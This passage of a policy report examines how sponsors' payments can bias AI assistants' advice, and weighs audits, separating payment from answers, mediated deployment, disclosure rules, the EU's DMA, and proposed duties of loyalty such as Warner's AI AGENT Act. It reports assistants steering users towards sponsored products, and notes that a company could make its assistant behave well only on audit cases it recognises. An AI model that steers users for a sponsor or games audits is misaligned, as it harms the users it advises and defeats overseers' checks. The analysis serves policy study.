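The main difficulty is that the auditor would need legal power to demand the sponsors' figures. A simpler audit would give every available assistant the same test cases and look for mistakes that most of them make in the same direction, such as the payday-loan suggestions in Wu and colleagues' test. It needs no confidential data, but it cannot show whether the mistakes come from an interest the sponsors share or from a gap in knowledge the models share.

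An audit also goes out of date when a sponsor's commissions change. If it finds that a sponsor is missing, somebody must still persuade that sponsor to build an assistant that patients or doctors will use.

### Keeping payment out of the answer

When a company keeps sponsors' payments out of the system that writes its answers, as OpenAI says it does, any positive weight on the user's welfare is enough to get the user plan A. This separation matters because, in the drug-advertisement experiment by Omar and colleagues, models chose a drug more often when they had just read an advertisement for it.

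A company could still let revenue influence advice indirectly, for example by keeping the versions of its model after which advertising income rises. Suppose it counts a fraction φ of each sponsor's payment in this way. In the three-plan example, plan A is worth 10w to the company, and plan C is worth at most 4w + 9φ. The user gets A if

w > 1.5φ.

With a welfare weight of 0.5, she is safe as long as φ is below one third. If the vendor's gain from C doubled, φ would have to be below one sixth. A slightly leaky separation can therefore still protect her, but the tolerable leak shrinks as sponsors' stakes grow.

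Outsiders need a way to measure how much sponsors influence an assistant's answers. An auditor could compare answers to the same questions during a sponsor's campaign and after it ends. This would catch advertisements that reach the model directly. Detecting influence through training would require comparing successive versions of the model, which also differ in many other ways.

Separation does not constrain a sponsor that runs the assistant itself. An employer that writes the instructions for its own benefits assistant can get favourable answers without paying anyone. Separation may also reduce revenue for a company that depends on advertising, which gives the company a continuing reason to weaken the rule.

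### Mediating which assistants get deployed

Sponsors influence a market before any conversation begins by deciding which assistants to deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this decision as a game. Each party chooses a model, its instructions and its tools, and how well that choice works depends on what the others choose. A mediator, such as a platform that hosts the assistants, can change the game by banning options, paying for some of them, recommending a combination or releasing information.

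In one example, two parties use AI to bargain over a contract. Each can choose a strong model or a cheap one, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both choose the cheap model, the second party adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model, but their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party's payoff falls slightly, to 3.85, so it would presumably oppose the ban.

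Madmon and Tennenholtz also use recorded results from bargaining between 13 language models. If the platform lets both sides use only Google's Gemini models, their combined payoff in equilibrium rises by about 11%. This works only if the platform also excludes one outdated Gemini model, because otherwise there is a second equilibrium that is worse than having no restriction. Recommending particular models, with vouchers for following the recommendation, raises the combined payoff by about 30% at an expected cost of 10% of the original payoff. The models are old, and the figures come from calculations on past games and have not been tested on a real platform.

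The "social welfare" in these examples is the combined payoff of the parties that deploy the assistants, which can conflict with the interests of the people they advise. Suppose two sellers share 100 users of the buy-or-not kind, and 60% of users would leave a biased assistant for an honest one. Each seller profits only from sales through its own assistant:

| Seller's own sales | Rival is biased | Rival is honest |
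|---|---|---|
| Seller is biased | 30 | 12 |
| Seller is honest | 24 | 15 |

The two sellers are in equilibrium when both are biased and also when both are honest. A mediator that maximised the sellers' combined payoff would recommend bias, which brings them 60 sales instead of 30.

A mediator acting for the users could get both sellers to be honest without paying anything, using a method that Madmon and Tennenholtz take from earlier work by Monderer and Tennenholtz. It would promise to pay a seller the value of seven sales if that seller is honest while its rival is biased. Honesty would then earn a seller 31 rather than 30 against a biased rival, and 15 rather than 12 against an honest one. Both sellers would therefore choose honesty, and the mediator would never owe the payment.

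The sellers have to believe the promise, and the mediator has to be able to tell an honest assistant from a biased one. It also matters who appoints the mediator. An employer that decides which assistants its staff may use could use that power to reward either honesty or low prices. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets correct themselves and that intervening in them could do more harm than good. They call for ways to identify where mediation is worthwhile.

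### The changes compared

| Change | Mechanism | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant the user pays for and controls | Sponsors can no longer pay the company that runs it | Worth $600 to $700 a year in the three-plan example; weaker buyers' models cost about 2% in *The Automated but Risky Game* | It may have less information and computing power than the sponsors |
| Cooperation between users' assistants | Avoids losses that loyal assistants cause one another | Proof by Sourbut and colleagues that loyalty and skill are not enough | Sellers' assistants can use the same abilities to collude |
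| Open access to platforms | Lets her bring an assistant the platform did not choose | Ninth Circuit ruling of August 2026 | Platforms can still forbid it in their terms of service |
| Portable memory | Cuts the cost of switching and lets rivals use her data | Theory only | Spreads private data; what an assistant has learned is hard to transfer |
| Choosing one assistant after a trial | Rewards the sponsor whose assistant serves her best | Selection theorem | Needs hundreds of test cases; the assistant may change afterwards |
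| Comparing several assistants | A sponsor can expose a rival's omission | Theory of opposed advisers | Takes time at every decision; fails if sponsors share a bias |
| Adding a missing interest | Reduces the market's alignment error | Proof, and fits to survey and film data | Sponsors' gains are mostly confidential |
| Separating payment from advice | Removes sponsors' payments from the choice of answer | Drug-advertisement experiment | Revenue may still influence training; no help if the sponsor runs the assistant |
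| Mediated deployment | Changes which assistants sponsors choose to offer | Gains of 11% and 30% in Madmon and Tennenholtz's calculations | The mediator may serve the sponsors instead of the users |

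## Which legal duties would change whom an assistant serves?

A company can decline most of these changes if they would cost it money. The law could require it to adopt them, or could regulate the advice itself. Agency law is an obvious place to start because it already requires human agents, such as lawyers, to put their clients' interests first.

### Why agency law does not settle the matter

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. The agent owes that person, the principal, a duty of loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests ahead of its own in everything the relationship covers. Nobody can write instructions for every situation, so the duty also guides what the agent does when the instructions don't cover a case.

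Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that software cannot consent to an agency relationship and has no assets to pay damages with. The company behind the assistant could consent, but Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would treat the company as the user's agent. A principal must directly control what the agent does, and a user has little control over OpenAI or her insurer.

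If a court treated an assistant as somebody's agent, it might well choose the sponsor as the principal. Desai and Riedl take an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, which counts it as correct behaviour for a shop's assistant to decline to sell a competitor's product and turn the conversation back to the shop's own. They conclude that if such an assistant were legally an agent, it would be the shop's agent and not the customer's. Agency law would then entitle the shop to the assistant's loyalty.

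The two works propose different remedies. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy assistants. Desai and Riedl would rather have engineers use agency law as a specification. Engineers already train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and could add loyalty. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The assistant buys one for $350, although another seller has the identical model for $300. The assistant has been helpful, but it has not been loyal if the more expensive seller pays the assistant's company a commission.

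Desai and Riedl also worry that companies will deny responsibility for software that the law treats as an agent in its own right. After its chatbot misinformed a passenger, Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The two proposals depend on each other more than their different starting points suggest. Without a legal duty, a company that earns commission on the $350 phonograph has little reason to train its model to find the cheaper one. But a statute alone might require something engineers cannot yet deliver.

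### Telling the user who pays

The mildest remedy is to make companies disclose commissions, referral fees and other ties that might influence an assistant. The endorsement guidelines of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, already call for disclosure of any connection that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of a recommendation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory cover AI assistants, but it is unclear whether the FTC will apply them that way.

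In the buy-or-not example, disclosure would raise a trusting user's score from 0.3 to 0.7, because she would ignore the advice once she learned that the vendor would recommend the treatment to anybody. She would score 1 with a loyal assistant, which would also give her good advice to follow.

She also learns little about the assistant's disclosure rule from knowing that a tie exists. To interpret a recommendation correctly, she would need to know how often the assistant recommends the treatment to people who don't need it. She would learn more from published test results than from a notice that the company "may earn a commission".

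Experiments with human advisers suggest caution about requiring disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was higher, and these advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they did not. The guessers allowed for the conflict, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than guessers who were not told about it.

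Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided it so that they would have nothing to disclose. On this evidence, a disclosure law might lead the maker of a general assistant to refuse affiliate fees. It would have less effect on a broker who depends on commissions.

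These results may not carry over to AI. Human advisers may exaggerate more after a disclosure because they feel the client has had fair warning, and a model with fixed instructions has no such reason to change. But the company that writes the instructions could make them more aggressive to offset users' scepticism. Users also have to notice the disclosure, and about half of the participants shown one in Tang and colleagues' chatbot experiment did not.

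Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative they can switch to. When an assistant acts for the user, she may never see the options it passed over.

### Banning self-preferencing

A stronger remedy is to ban companies from favouring their own products. In the models, this removes one sponsor's offer but leaves the others in place.

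Suppose the vendor in the three-plan example runs the assistant and has a welfare weight of 0.5. The assistant recommends the vendor's own plan C, and the user gets $400. Under a ban on self-preferencing, the vendor can no longer count its own gain from C, but the employer can still pay for a recommendation of B. The user then gets $600, while A would give her $1,000. For the assistant to recommend A, the law would have to cover outside payments too.

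The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts self-preferencing by "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services, such as search engines and app stores. *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), written for the law's first review, counts seven gatekeepers with 23 such services. The DMA also requires gatekeepers to let users move their data elsewhere for free and in real time, which would help with the portable memory that Kapoor and colleagues want.

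AI assistants are not on the DMA's list of services. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence*, a law firm's analysis, describes two ways the law could still cover them. An assistant might fit a listed category, such as "virtual assistant", and have a provider large enough to be a gatekeeper. Or a gatekeeper might build AI into a service that the Commission has already designated, for example by putting an assistant in its marketplace's search bar. ICLE, an American research centre, notes that a new company with a stand-alone assistant that fits no category falls outside the DMA, however important it becomes.

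The Commission has been considering whether to designate AI assistants under the DMA. Crofts (2026), in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation*, reports that large technology companies were telling the Commission in June how many people used their assistants. But according to AppleMagazine, the Commission had not designated any major virtual assistant.

In August, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* suggests this makes a DMA designation more plausible, since search engines are on the DMA's list. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in an assessment of ChatGPT's risks and publish a repository of its advertisements. The repository should help researchers find out who is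 paying to reach users, but it does not oblige ChatGPT to recommend the best product.

### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four obligations for companies whose assistants act for consumers. In June 2026, the office of Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of a bill with a similar aim, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. It would let people appoint their own assistants to act for them on large online platforms and impose duties on those assistants.

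| Obligation in the Stanford brief | Closest rule in the June draft | Effect in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose commercial ties that could influence the assistant | No specific rule, but the user can ask for a record of the assistant's actions | Helps her judge the advice |
| Don't steer her towards the company's or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine her interests | No benefit to the assistant at her expense, and no foreseeable harm to her | Raises the welfare weight or rules out some offers |
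| Use her data only to carry out her instructions, unless she gives informed consent | Much the same, but no consent can permit use for advertising | Makes it harder to tailor advice for sponsors |
| Obtain her consent before certain high-stakes actions | No general rule, but the FTC may set special terms for sensitive settings | Gives her a chance to refuse |

The third row shows a disagreement about how far to rely on consent. In its review of the DMA, the Commission found that when gatekeepers had to ask before combining people's data across services, more than 45% of users of some gatekeepers refused, and in some cases up to 90% did. Many people evidently use a real choice when they have one. But the Commission also found that the design of the consent screen strongly affects the answer, so a company that wants permission can make refusal awkward.

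Under the brief's proposal, a company would owe these duties only when its assistant acts with authority delegated by the user, and only within the delegated task. Genasci Smith and colleagues want to begin with fields such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. These limits make the proposal easier to defend, but they may exclude an assistant that recommends plan C and lets the user enrol by herself. Most of the steering in the experiments on AI models took this form.

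The traditional duty of loyalty is stricter than a requirement to give the user's welfare a high weight. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing. A similar rule for assistants would forbid some kinds of steering that do no harm. The brief's second obligation applies only when steering materially undermines the user's interests, so it permits small losses.

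How far a duty raises the weight depends on enforcement. Suppose there is a probability p that a regulator or court catches a company that steers a user, and that the company must then pay m times her loss. Its effective welfare weight rises from w to

w + pm.

In the three-plan example, a shared assistant with a weight of 0.5 recommends A only if its weight rises above 1.5, so pm has to exceed 1. Simple compensation (m = 1) would not be enough even if every breach were discovered. If only one in ten were discovered, damages would have to be more than ten times the user's loss, or over $6,000 for a loss of $600. A fixed fine of $10,000 per user would be enough if the chance of paying it were above 6%.

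### Gaps in the AI AGENT Act

Warner's draft provides for such fines by telling the FTC to treat each affected user as a separate violation. Companies that provide assistants would have to register with the FTC, which could remove them for breaking the rules. Users could not waive the duties by accepting terms of service. Independent bodies could certify an assistant, and the FTC would then presume it complied unless someone showed otherwise.

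The wording of the main ban is weaker than its purpose. It forbids an assistant from acting in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", and the draft defines a custodial user agent as software. Read literally, the ban would not cover a commission, because a commission benefits the company and not the software. The separate bans on foreseeable harm and on defying the user's reasonable expectations might cover it, but naming the provider in the main ban would be safer.

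The draft also places most duties on the software itself, and Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that this would make those duties unenforceable. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance and is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. An isolated breach might therefore have no consequences for anyone.

The draft bill goes further on platform access than the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity. It would bar platforms from changing their terms of use to unreasonably keep out authorised assistants, though platforms could set security standards and charge fees in proportion to their costs. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill provides for a separate access route for assistants and does not address those that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does.

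A platform's own assistant would face the same duties. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon shopper who chooses Alexa, which would then have to serve her interests rather than Amazon's. But the duties would not stop sellers from writing product pages to influence assistants. Davis Wright Tremaine expects more of this as assistants learn to ignore ordinary advertising, and predicts that legitimate persuasion will be hard to separate from interference.

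Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It is not law, and it does not settle who bears the loss when an assistant misunderstands its user. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines, for example, a traveller who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected.

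### What existing law covers

For now, the FTC's general powers matter more in the United States. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any business. An assistant that called itself independent while favouring a sponsor would probably be deceptive. The FTC's AI cases in 2024 concerned simpler claims, such as DoNotPay's exaggerations about what its AI lawyer could do.

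The FTC's power over unfair practices could reach further. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A user cannot reasonably avoid steering she cannot see. Her loss may be small, but a loss of $50 on each of a million phonographs totals $50 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to the FTC's recent actions against manipulative website designs as a possible precedent, though it is uncertain which practices by AI assistants the agency would treat as unfair.

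State law adds little. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version focuses on transparency and limited rights over automated decisions. Other state laws mostly deal with narrow problems, such as deepfakes and political advertising.

In Europe, the AI Act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's choices and cause significant harm. This might cover an assistant that frightened a patient into buying a useless treatment, but it would seldom cover one that mentioned a sponsor's plan first. The Act's other main rules depend on a system's intended use. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that categories based on intended use miss harms like an undisclosed preference for products that pay commission.

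### Can a company be loyal to its users?

Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that online platforms should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and at a company such as Facebook the shareholders profit from advertising that depends on users' data and attention. Khan and Pozen doubted that directors could be loyal to both groups when the business model puts their interests in conflict.

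Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in health care and finance already manage this conflict, and that their duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. Directors must also pursue profit within the law. If the expected penalty for steering exceeds what sponsors will pay for it, loyal advice is more profitable. The objection still holds where enforcement is weak, because directors answer to two groups but only the shareholders can remove them.

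Weak enforcement is a serious possibility, because the user seldom learns that her assistant has passed over a better option, and her loss is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. Goodman notes that an assistant's honest mistake about what a user wants can be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing. The assistant's account of its reasoning is not reliable enough to show which one occurred. Goodman also worries about the regulator, because the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies such as the FTC.

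An auditor can find a pattern that no individual user could. Suppose the auditor gives an assistant 100 choices between two equally suitable products and decides at random which one belongs to the company's partner. An assistant that ignores the partnership should pick the partner's product about 50 times. It would pick it 65 times or more by chance in only about 0.2% of such audits. Honest mistakes would not consistently favour the partner, so the auditor would not need to know why the assistant made each choice. The auditor must control the test cases, though, and a company that recognised them could make its assistant behave well on them.

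A duty of loyalty might also make free assistants harder to finance. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's limits on data and self-dealing to push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions, flat fees or business sponsorship. But Desai and Riedl cite a report that only 2% of American households have a generative AI subscription, compared with 25% that pay for streaming.

Some users could lose more if a biased assistant were withdrawn than they lose from its bias. In the opening example, the insurer's assistant left the employee $400 worse off than a loyal one would have, but $1,100 better off than she would have been with no advice. If a duty of loyalty led the insurer to withdraw the assistant, and she could not afford another, she would lose the $1,100.

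That is a better argument for starting with expensive decisions, where loyal advice is worth much more than it costs to provide, than for having no duty at all. A company with such a duty could still show ads beside an answer, as long as they did not influence it and the law allowed the company to match them to the question. Warner's draft might not allow that matching, because it bars an assistant's provider from using the user's data for advertising, with no exception for the current conversation.

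### When the employer is the client

Sponsorship by businesses, one alternative to advertising, creates another form of the same conflict. When an employer buys an assistant for its staff, the employer is the client, and the assistant follows the employer's instructions. By Desai and Riedl's reasoning, if such an assistant were anyone's agent, it would be the employer's. Agency law would then treat the worker as a third party, to whom the assistant owes no loyalty.

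The employer would still be responsible for what its assistant told her. If the assistant gave her false information about her cover and she relied on it, the employer could hardly avoid liability by blaming the software, a defence that failed for Air Canada. But this would not protect her from a poor recommendation that contained no false statements.

The new proposals would not help her much. Genasci Smith and colleagues write about assistants in consumer settings. Warner's draft covers consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million American customers, so it would leave out an employer's benefits website.

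An older American law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), gives workers some protection. It governs most health plans that private employers provide. Genasci Smith and colleagues take it as a model because it imposes duties on people only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. Whoever administers a plan must act solely in the interest of its members, but an employer owes them no such duty when it designs the plan or decides how much workers will pay for it.

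The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996). Varity had persuaded employees to move to a new subsidiary by assuring them their benefits would be safe, although it knew the subsidiary was insolvent. The company argued that it had spoken only as an employer, but the Court held that it had been acting as the plan's administrator and had breached its duty of loyalty.

The division roughly follows the one between paying a user and informing her. An employer may make plan B cheap and plan A expensive, which is the kind of influence the common-agency models describe. If its benefits assistant misleads her about what the plans cover, it may be breaking the law. An assistant that makes no false statement but always mentions the employer's preferred plan first falls between the two. Courts would have to decide whether ranking the plans counts as administering them. They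 would also have to decide who is responsible, since a software company that supplies the assistant but has no say over the plan may owe the workers no duty.

A worker therefore has good reason to ask whose instructions a workplace assistant follows. An employer that does not want to promise loyalty could at least have the assistant answer that question truthfully. It could also let her take the plan documents and her own claims data to an assistant of her choice.
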